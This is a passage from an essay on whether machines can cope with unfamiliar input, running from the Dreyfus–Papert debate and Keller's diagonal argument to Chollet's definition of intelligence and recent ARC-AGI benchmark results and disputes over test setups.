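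Logicians have made good progress on the original problem, for example by having a program assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. This doesn't help the third robot, which, like Dreyfus's gambler, needs to identify what is relevant without checking everything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor regarded this wider problem as a deep barrier to general thinking, while Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that an attention mechanism could select what to ignore.

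### What Dreyfus conceded

Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical object that presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. If so, equations could in principle describe it, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them. He denied that this shows people think in separate steps. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, even though a computer can calculate the result step by step. He also thought simulating the brain this way was hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

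This concession means that open-ended input can't defeat every possible digital computer, since a simulated brain that behaved like a real one would bet on horses as well as a person does. At most, it defeats programs that work from facts and rules someone has made explicit. Dreyfus could avoid this conclusion if intelligent behaviour also needs a body, a possibility he mentioned in a footnote but didn't defend there.

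Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that it is mathematically impossible for machines to emulate the human mind, because no mathematical model can capture such a complex system well enough. Even if they are right about models of the brain, a machine may not need one. AlphaZero, for example, plays better chess than any person without simulating a chess player.

### Papert's reply

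Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus was then teaching, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected above all to the standard set in step 4. A machine that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but so will any human who isn't "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective". A gambler who has never heard of the allergy loses money too. Papert said Dreyfus had committed the "superhuman human fallacy" by crediting people with access to an infinity of facts and then faulting machines for lacking it.

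Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine a program as proof that there couldn't be one. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that computers can't interpret words in context. Each word's meaning depends on the context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied with two equations:

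x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Adding these equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, yet by the same reasoning nobody could solve them, because x depends on y and y depends on x. He also described a program by Adolfo Guzmán that divided a line drawing into separate solid objects. The program combined clues such as T-shaped junctions, which are ambiguous individually, into an interpretation of the whole scene.

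Dreyfus had also used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. He was sure that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal. Papert reported that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one.

These replies show that Dreyfus hadn't proved his case, but they don't show that a machine could manage everyday life. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem. He thought a truly intelligent system would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and the main obstacles were money and a shortage of talented people. Later events favored Dreyfus on this point. From 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had people write down common sense for a computer, one statement at a time. After decades and millions of statements, it still hadn't produced a program with ordinary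 common sense.

### What learned rules changed

Papert also imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers without a copy of its program could easily describe its sorting criterion approximately but might never find the exact one. Papert joked that someone who didn't know what was inside could easily exclaim that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". He was defending programs that people had written, but the example fits learned rules even better, because even the designers of a system that learns its rules are in the observers' position.

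The premise that a person must tell the machine what is relevant does not hold for learned rules, because training adjusts how much each part of the input affects the output. In most language models, a mechanism called attention also calculates, for each word, how strongly each earlier word should influence its interpretation. If a text mentions that a jockey fought with the horse's owner, the model can connect the fight with the race without a hand-written rule about such fights, because it has learned from many texts about quarrels, loyalty and sport.

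Learning also stops the regress of planning programs. The network doesn't need a higher program to identify what is essential, because training adjusts its weights whenever its outputs are wrong. A person still sets the goal by choosing what counts as wrong. But Dreyfus had allowed that a programmer could stop the regress by distinguishing the essential from the inessential for the machine, and supplying a measure of error is much less work.

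Step 1 is still true, since the networks run on digital computers that process definite numbers. But it doesn't have the consequence Dreyfus expected, because definite numbers can represent a slight suspicion or a vague resemblance, much as the definite pixels of a digital photograph can show fog.

Part of the difficulty remains, because a network can weigh only the facts that reach it. If nobody mentions the fight, it can't take the fight into account. A gambler has the same limit but can visit the stables and ask around. A program that can search for information can also look for missing facts, but it has to guess where to look. The 2025 benchmark makes this part easier by posing the frame problem to a language model as a written question, since whoever wrote the question has already left out most facts about the world.

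Dreyfus thought neural networks avoided some of the faults of hand-written programs, but in 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that the problem would return as one of generalisation. Many rules fit the examples a network is trained on, and they argued that it would reliably pick the rules people pick only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a body like ours. Dreyfus liked to tell the story of a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but networks do make this kind of mistake.

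Writers who follow Dreyfus now make similar points about language models. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) restates his view that human thinking is embedded in a constantly shifting context, which static rules can't fully capture. A language model's weights usually don't change while people use it, so in one sense its rule is static. But a static rule can respond to a changing context. The rules of chess, for example, stay the same throughout a game, but the legal moves depend on the position.

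*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on Dreyfus and the philosopher Martin Heidegger to discuss why such models state falsehoods fluently. Invented facts are good evidence that a model often fails to identify what its answer should depend on, but weaker evidence of a limit in principle, because the models may improve and people also misremember things with confidence. The remaining dispute is whether a sense of relevance requires needs and a body, which the argument from the infinity of facts doesn't settle.

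### Keller's diagonal argument

Keller's argument doesn't depend on who wrote a program or how it works, so it covers learned rules too. It concerns yes-or-no properties of whole numbers that a program can check, such as being odd. Like Post's results, it also applies to any data that numbers can encode. Keller encodes a string of 0s and 1s by putting a 1 in front, reading the result as a binary number and subtracting 1. The string 01 becomes 101, which is binary for 5, so its number is 4.

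Suppose that a program lists properties one after another, and that each of them gives an answer for every number. The list might begin like this:

| Number | Odd | Divisible by 3 | At most 3 | Prime | Flipped diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **yes** | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | **no** | yes |

The diagonal, in bold, is yes, no, yes, no. Flipping each answer gives no, yes, no, yes, which is the last column. This column differs from "odd" in its answer for 1, from "divisible by 3" in its answer for 2, from "at most 3" in its answer for 3 and from "prime" in its answer for 4.

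The real list goes on forever, and so does the flipped diagonal. If Aₙ is the nth property on the list, the new property N is

N(n) = not Aₙ(n)

N isn't on the list. If it were, it would have some position m, and N(m) would equal Aₘ(m), but N(m) is by definition the opposite of Aₘ(m). This proof closely resembles the one about the numbers outside K.

Keller compares a program to a vacuum cleaner, which can clean everything in a flat except its own inside. Adding an AI model to the program doesn't help, because the model is also an algorithm and the same operation works on it. Keller defines a generally intelligent system as one that can solve every solvable problem, and concludes that no algorithm can do this, however much hardware it has.

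Keller (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that write software. For some requests, any such system must produce either an incorrect program or nothing.

### Does every program miss the same thing?

The proof shows that every program of this kind misses some property, but not that they all miss the same one. If the four properties in the table were the whole list, one missing property would be "even", and a programmer could easily add it.

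Keller accepts that people can close any particular gap by extending the program, but claims that the program can't do this for itself. Someone could build the flipping step into it, but Keller (2023) points out that the larger program would have a gap of its own, as with Post's lists. This is correct, and it rules out a program that lists every such property and nothing else. But it doesn't follow that any of these gaps matters. A program might cover everything people will ever want to know and miss only properties that nobody would think of without reading the program's text.

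The missing property is also computable. To find N(n), a program generates the list up to the nth property, applies that property to n and flips the answer. Another program could write this one, given the text of the program that generates the list. In the essay that sets out the proof, Keller notes that it is strange for a mechanical operation to produce what the machine can't, and promises to return to the point.

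A later essay in the series offers the explanation that an algorithm can't refer to itself as a whole, so it can't apply the flipping step to itself, whereas mathematicians and programmers step outside their methods all the time. This is wrong as a general claim about programs. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own complete text and use it in a calculation, and programmers amuse themselves by writing programs that print their own text. The actual problem is more specific. Suppose a program adds its own flipped diagonal to its list, at position 9. To find its answer for 9, it must first find that same answer and then flip it, so it runs forever. The program can refer to itself, but neither a program nor a person can give an answer that is the opposite of itself.

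A universal machine makes the gap look even smaller. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary computer is one except that its memory is limited. This single fixed machine can run any program it receives, so it can check any computable property once it has the right instructions. Keller (2026) grants that a program can list every program, including those for all the computable properties. But it can't determine which of them always give an answer. Keller also explains that the diagonal proof fails for the full list, because a program that never gives an answer leaves an empty cell with nothing to flip.

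Keller can still reply that somebody has to supply the right instructions. This changes the question from what a machine can compute to what it can find without help, which seems a better question about intelligence.

A machine that learns doesn't have to wait for instructions, and what it can do isn't fixed, because it takes in new data. Keller answers that every learning algorithm has blind spots too. Sterkenburg (2026) gives strong support for this in *Solomonoff Induction*, explaining that no learning method is universal. Each must make restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. One of the proofs generalises a diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

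A simple version uses a program that predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose it predicts 0 at the start and afterwards predicts that the last symbol will repeat. We can defeat it by always writing the opposite of its prediction. It predicts 0, so we write 1. It then predicts 1, so we write 0, and the string continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The program is wrong every time, although a child would soon see the pattern. Defeating a cleverer program takes a more complicated string, but the same method always produces one, and some other program could always predict that string perfectly.

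So taking in data doesn't remove the limit. However, the recipe depends on an opponent who knows exactly what the learner will predict and always does the opposite, which weather, faces and horse races don't do. Losing every round to such an opponent doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

### Do people escape the limit?

The argument separates people from machines only if people are free of the limit. Keller openly assumes that they are. This assumption, called the Creativity Hypothesis, holds that people can break out of any formal scheme. Keller describes the rest of the series as an investigation of its consequences, and in August 2026 still stated it conditionally, writing "if human cognition is creative in this sense".

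Keller gives some reasons for believing it. If people had the same limits as algorithms, there would be computable patterns they could never grasp. Human knowledge also keeps branching, and nobody has made history or sociology an exact science with one settled method. Keller takes this as evidence that no formal theory of people can be complete.

The evidence fits other explanations just as well. Societies might be too complicated to predict even if every person in them were an algorithm, just as nobody could work out what Emil Post's short rule for strings of 0s and 1s would do in every case. There are surely also computable patterns that no person will ever grasp, such as one whose shortest description fills a trillion pages. Keller (2026) would reply that no one person possesses reason in finished form, because many people build it together over generations. Keller also links innovation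 to the growth of storage, from clay tablets to computers. But machines can also share results and add storage, so neither point sets people apart.

The idea that people exceed all programs is at least consistent. Toby Ord and Tien Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, show that the diagonal argument produces a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its *own* diagonal. A more powerful type could compute the diagonal of all ordinary programs without contradiction, but it would have its own diagonal, which it couldn't compute. Extra power would therefore change what a machine can't compute without removing all such limits. To avoid this conclusion for people, Keller says that human thinking has no fixed form and so isn't a type of machine at all, but this claim is part of the hypothesis and can't be evidence for it.

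The hypothesis also conflicts with Dreyfus's concession. If a computer could simulate a brain, some program could do whatever the brain does. Keller would have to say that some of the brain's physics cannot be computed, and does cite a result about physics. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every material, whether it has a "spectral gap", a minimum energy needed to excite it from its lowest state. But their proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. A program could in principle calculate the gap for any finite piece of these materials, and brains are finite.

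Papert's complaint about Dreyfus therefore also applies to Keller. "Able to solve every solvable problem" is a superhuman standard, and nobody has shown that anyone meets it.

### What a finite rulebook must contain

Another recent argument instead draws a conclusion in the machine's favour from unlimited input. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for handling the symbols to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following such rules isn't understanding. Choi asks what the rulebook would have to contain.

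A questioner can ask for the product of any two whole numbers, so a book that stored every answer separately would need infinitely many entries. A finite book can cover every question only if it contains a general method, such as long multiplication. The method also works for questions that nobody listed.

Choi turns this into a measure called intelligence density:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, and C is the length of its full description. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, which gives a density of about 0.01, and the density falls as the table grows. The method of long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject when its density rises in this way, and merely memorises it when the density falls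 as it does for the table.

Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, does very badly on this measure. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it needs 10^400 entries, and its density is about 10^−400. Nobody could build it, because the observable universe has far too few atoms.

One part can serve infinitely many occasions, which answers Descartes's worry that no machine could have enough parts for all the occasions of life. The argument also shows that a machine that copes with a vast range of questions, like one that plays chess, can't just be looking up stored answers. The strict proof needs unlimited input, which no real conversation provides. People make mistakes with long multiplication too, so a machine could pass for a person without being able to multiply numbers of every size. For real conversations, the lookup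 table is ruled out by its size, because 10^400 entries are as unobtainable as infinitely many.

Generalising in this sense is a much weaker achievement than coping with unknown input. The set of correct multiplications is decidable, and a cheap calculator contains a general method for finding them. Choi extends the argument to geography, history and hypothetical questions because each also allows infinitely many questions, but that isn't enough, since ELIZA could respond to any sentence, often by turning it back into a question. Choi's requirement that the outputs be independent rules out such tricks, but it is much harder to check for conversation than for arithmetic.

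The rulebook argument also doesn't contradict Keller's. A finite program can cover infinitely many cases without covering every case. For example, a method for multiplying works on infinitely many numbers but doesn't determine whether a number is prime.

Choi limits the claims about meaning to subjects in which someone can specify what counts as a correct answer. A horse race partly meets that condition, because the finishing order shows who was right. Before the race, though, nobody can specify which facts a good bet should take into account, and Choi's proof doesn't show whether a finite method for choosing them exists.

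## How well do machines handle input they were not prepared for?

Nobody has shown that unfamiliar input must defeat machines, which leaves the question of how real machines cope with it. That depends on what is unfamiliar. From the mildest case to the most severe, a machine may meet

- a new example of a known class, such as a photograph of a cat that wasn't in its training data;
- a new class, such as a fox, when the program knows only cats and dogs;
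- a new task, such as a puzzle that asks for something the program has never had to do;
- new rules, as in a game that nobody has explained, where the player has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning.

The order is rough, since a very strange photograph can be harder than a simple new task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a similar ranking. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs copes with "known unknowns". A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would cope with situations its makers couldn't have foreseen, within one broad field. The top level is for systems that can handle entirely new tasks in almost any field. At the time, Chollet thought that only living things belonged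 there, and that arguably no AI system had reached even the level of the coffee-making robot.

Chollet also points out that a situation can be new to a program without being new to its developer. Input is fully unknown only if it is new to both. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle was new to the program, but Evans had studied such puzzles and written a method for them, so in Chollet's view Evans had done the solving.

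### New examples and new classes

Machine learning programs have always been meant to handle new examples, and they usually succeed, though small differences in the input can make them less accurate. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by following the procedure used to build ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Programs that had done well on the old test photographs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones.

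An ordinary classifier cannot handle a new class, because it can only choose among the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained on only cats and dogs has to label a fox as one or the other. It may also assign that label a high probability, since the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" always add up to 100%.

Walter Scheirer and colleagues set out the alternative in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013): an open-set recogniser, which identifies the classes it was trained on and rejects everything else. The paper represents each picture as a point in a space. A simple classifier draws a boundary between the cats and the dogs and labels everything on one side "cat", including points far from any cat in its training data. Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only points between the two are labelled "cat".

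They also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2T / (E + R))

T is the number of classes in the training data, R is the number the system has to recognise, and E is the number that appear in the test. Suppose a program trains on 10 kinds of animal and has to recognise those 10, but the test contains 30 kinds. Then 2T/(E + R) is 20/40, and its square root is about 0.71, so the openness is about 0.29. If the test contained only the 10 familiar kinds, the openness would be 0. With 190 kinds it would be about 0.68, and it approaches 1 as the number of kinds in the test grows.

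The openness measure depends only on the number of classes, not on how similar they are. Twenty species of wild cat would be much harder to tell from a house cat than twenty kinds of furniture would, but both sets would give the same openness. The tester also has to know how many classes are unknown to the machine, so the measure is better suited to laboratory tests than to real-world use.

Programs may not need a special mechanism to notice new classes. Sagar Vaze and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that the better a network was at telling known classes apart, the better it tended to be at rejecting unknown ones. The best face-recognition programs, which reject nearly all strangers, fit this pattern. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a question that has no answer or leaves out something essential. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave such questions to 20 models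 in *AbstentionBench* (2025) and found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result suggests that getting better at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model better at recognising questions that can't be answered.

Some programs can also recognize classes that nobody trained them to sort. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It sorted ImageNet's photographs, given only the names of the classes, about as accurately as a well-known network that had trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. But CLIP's training pictures must have included many cats and foxes. It is hard to find an everyday class that is new to a model trained on so much data, which is one reason researchers turned to new tasks.

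### Definitions that require the unfamiliar

Three definitions treat handling the unfamiliar as the core of intelligence. AI researcher Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, so it must ration its time and memory. It must work in real time, since a new task can arrive at any moment and an answer may come too late to be useful. It must also be open, with no restrictions on what others may tell it or ask it to do.

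Chess only half meets this standard, because players lack the resources to calculate the best move but never face a new kind of task. Wang says that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however good that ability is. He also counts an adjustment as adaptive if past experience supports it, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment fails. A test score can't settle how intelligent a system is in Wang's sense, because a sensible learner may be unlucky.

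In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) distinguish skill, which achieves a particular goal under known conditions, from intelligence, which creates new skills for previously unknown conditions. An agent is more intelligent if it can reach more varied goals, in more varied worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. When all the conditions are known, skill can substitute for intelligence. This comes close to step 3 of the original argument and explains why success at a well-defined task is weak evidence of intelligence, because someone may have supplied the skill.

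Chollet turns the idea into a formula. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ q(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- ω is how much we value the task. A measure of human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that have nothing to do with human life.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and q(C) is the probability of that course. The sum runs over all such courses, so a system that succeeds only sometimes gets a lower score.
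- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing given what the system contained at the start and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant and new information that the system received in training, also as a share of the solution.

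Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience as shares, using the length of programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system's starting knowledge would save 600 of them, its priors are 0.6. Two learners with priors of 0.1 might reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, one with experience of 0.2 and the other with 0.4. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for the quicker learner and 0.5/0.5, or 1, for the slower one.

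A program that starts out with the whole solution scores zero, because it has nothing left to generalise. This supports step 4, that success at chess is no evidence of intelligence, better than the claim that chess is definable does. A developer can get a program to almost any level of chess skill through built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million training games. Chollet notes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with an ability that would also be useful for other things, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

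Chollet's formula has serious faults. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that the generalisation difficulty depends on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The formula also relies on the length of the shortest program, which no program can calculate in every case, or even estimate to within a fixed margin. Gurevich suggests treating the mathematics as inspiration. This does little to undermine Chollet's position, since he offered the definition as a useful guide, not as the one true account.

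Not all definitions of intelligence centre on novelty. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six kinds of definition, says that none is widely accepted, and prefers one based on predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. But Chollet's definition has had the most influence on testing, because he published a set of puzzles with it.

### One puzzle, step by step

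Each of the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that people are thought to have from a very early age, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

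In one of the public puzzles, each input is a 3 by 3 grid with some coloured cells on a black background, and each output is 9 by 9. The pairs look like this, with filled squares for the coloured cells:

```
Input      Output

■ □ ■      ■ □ ■ □ □ □ ■ □ ■
■ □ ■      ■ □ ■ □ □ □ ■ □ ■
■ ■ □      ■ ■ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ □
           ■ □ ■ □ □ □ ■ □ ■
           ■ □ ■ □ □ □ ■ □ ■
           ■ ■ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ □
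           ■ □ ■ ■ □ ■ □ □ □
           ■ □ ■ ■ □ ■ □ □ □
           ■ ■ □ ■ ■ □ □ □ □
```

1. The output is three times as wide and three times as high, so perhaps the rule enlarges the picture. But then each coloured cell would become a solid 3 by 3 block, and the blocks have gaps in them.
2. Perhaps the rule repeats the picture nine times. But three of the nine blocks are empty.
3. The blocks that contain a copy of the picture are in the same places as the coloured cells of the input. So the rule replaces each coloured cell with a copy of the whole picture and leaves the rest black. This fits all the examples.

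People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from this first set. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that two people who tried the set scored 97% and 98%. According to Pfister and Jud, the best program in a 2020 competition solved only 21% of the hidden puzzles, the best in 2023 solved 30%, and the 2024 winner solved 53.5%. Soon afterwards OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a similar set, using computing time worth an estimated $346,000.

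Pfister and Jud don't think this made o3 intelligent. They argue that every rule in the puzzles combines a small stock of operations, such as copying, mirroring and recolouring. A solver can also check a candidate rule against the examples before answering. A machine can therefore try enormous numbers of combinations until one fits. Most problems in life don't come with a list of operations, and we often have to act on a solution, such as a choice of career, before we can test it.

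This is a good objection to treating the puzzles as a complete test of intelligence, but it explains less well how a solver succeeds. Even ten operations allow a million sequences of six, so a solver that finds the right one early must have some way of choosing where to look, as a chess player does.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for, and people need about five minutes for each. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

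### Games without rules or goals

Solvers of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are told to find the rule and fill in the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, a set of small games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must experiment to find out what each key does, which objects matter, what is dangerous and what completes a level. In the prompt, AI models are told only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win.

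In the game code-named tu93, for example, the player moves through a maze. Early levels are mainly about finding the way. Later levels add guards to fight and moving patrols, so a player who has worked out the maze has to notice that the old rules are no longer enough. Green doesn't mean "go" in these games, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys.

Since nobody can compute Chollet's formula, the test measures efficiency by counting moves. The score for a level is

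min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the machine made and h is the number a fairly good human player needed. A machine that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones. The formula punishes blind trial and error, and it means that a score of 1% doesn't show that a machine completed only 1% of the levels.

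The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level. The figure therefore describes people as a group, and a typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

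When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Mowshowitz gives the November figures for the standard setup, the last of them in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The July and September figures come from OpenAI and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

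With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it overstates how well people did overall. Once a model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to win.

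The records of its games also show that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to note where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment that let it write and run programs, it wrote a program to find routes in the game tu93, then one for the fights and another for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is much closer to forming and testing a theory than to looking up an answer.

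People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Which setup is fair?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on the test as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores only 62.7% with the test's own software. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use.

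The dispute began in July, when OpenAI looked into the poor scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each move, and the standard setup discarded that reasoning afterwards. The setup kept a record of the moves and some brief notes, but dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

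According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every model keeps the comparison fair. Its early tests had given it good reason to be wary of special setups. In those tests, researchers studied three of the games and then built software around Claude Opus 4.6. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but made no difference on another game. Most of the ingenuity had come from the researchers, as it had with Evans's puzzle program.

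OpenAI's two settings are different, because they contain no information about the games. They also make the test more like the one people took, since a person doesn't forget every thought after each move. With these settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. This suggests that the standard setup lowered its score mainly by making it forget, so the adapted score is probably the better guide to whether the model can work out unknown rules. The standard score, which ARC Prize now publishes alongside the adapted one, is still useful for comparing models, and Claude Fable 5.2's 79% shows that a model can do well in the standard setup by keeping good notes.

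### Can a company practise for a secret test?

Developers can train a model for any published test. They can have it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may be only a new example of a familiar class. The original argument then applies to the benchmark too, because the benchmark is another set of inputs that somebody has managed to define.

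The foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests, whether by accident or on purpose. While checking one of Google's Gemini 3 models, it found that the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test, so the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

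The usual safeguard is to keep the test tasks secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the designers deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. They also tried to make every game distinct, and judged two games too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The ARC Prize Foundation ignores scores on the public games, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

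Half of the hidden games are slightly exposed, because testing a company's model means sending the games to the company's computers. The other half are for a competition in which programs run without internet access, so leaked answers can't easily explain its results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the December 2026 winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles.

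*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboards. The entry runs a freely available language model on modest hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write programs that might transform the grids, test them, and pass them on for revision. Pfister and Jud could fairly call this trying things out, although the model writes the programs itself instead of combining operations from a fixed list. For ARC-AGI-3, the system plays test games that were not in its training. It tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out.

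Secrecy protects against memorised answers, but it can't stop a developer from practising the same type of game. Frieder's system was built for these two tests, and outsiders can't tell how many similar games the big companies' models have played in training. This is less damaging than it sounds, because people practise too, and most of the human testers had surely played video games before. Models have also succeeded at new games of other kinds. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended, though it is a sequel and has a lot in common with the older game.

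Each ARC-AGI-3 game is also a rule-bounded problem, like chess, but the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The machines have therefore shown that they can discover a definition they weren't given, which goes well beyond step 2 of the argument, where a machine only applies a definition. They haven't shown that they can cope where no definition exists. ARC Prize similarly warns that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

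### Failing at easy questions

A machine that masters strange games can still get simple questions wrong. Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The average for these five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst performance.

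Occasional slips could explain the fall. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. A person answering the same simple questions over and over would sometimes slip too. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on an assistant that misreads one easy request in thirty still needs to check its work.

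Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text. Weak visual perception may also have lowered the early scores on ARC-AGI-3. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based games whose rules the player has to discover, includes an experiment with five games modelled on ARC-AGI-3 but written as short strings of characters instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer moves than the models. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape.

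The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes the opposite view, that perception wasn't what held the models back. Its evidence is the game on which Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with specially built software, although the format of the grids stayed the same. This shows that the model could read one game's grids well enough when someone had told it how to approach them, but not that it could read every game's grids or would have noticed the right details without help.

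## What would count as an original thought?

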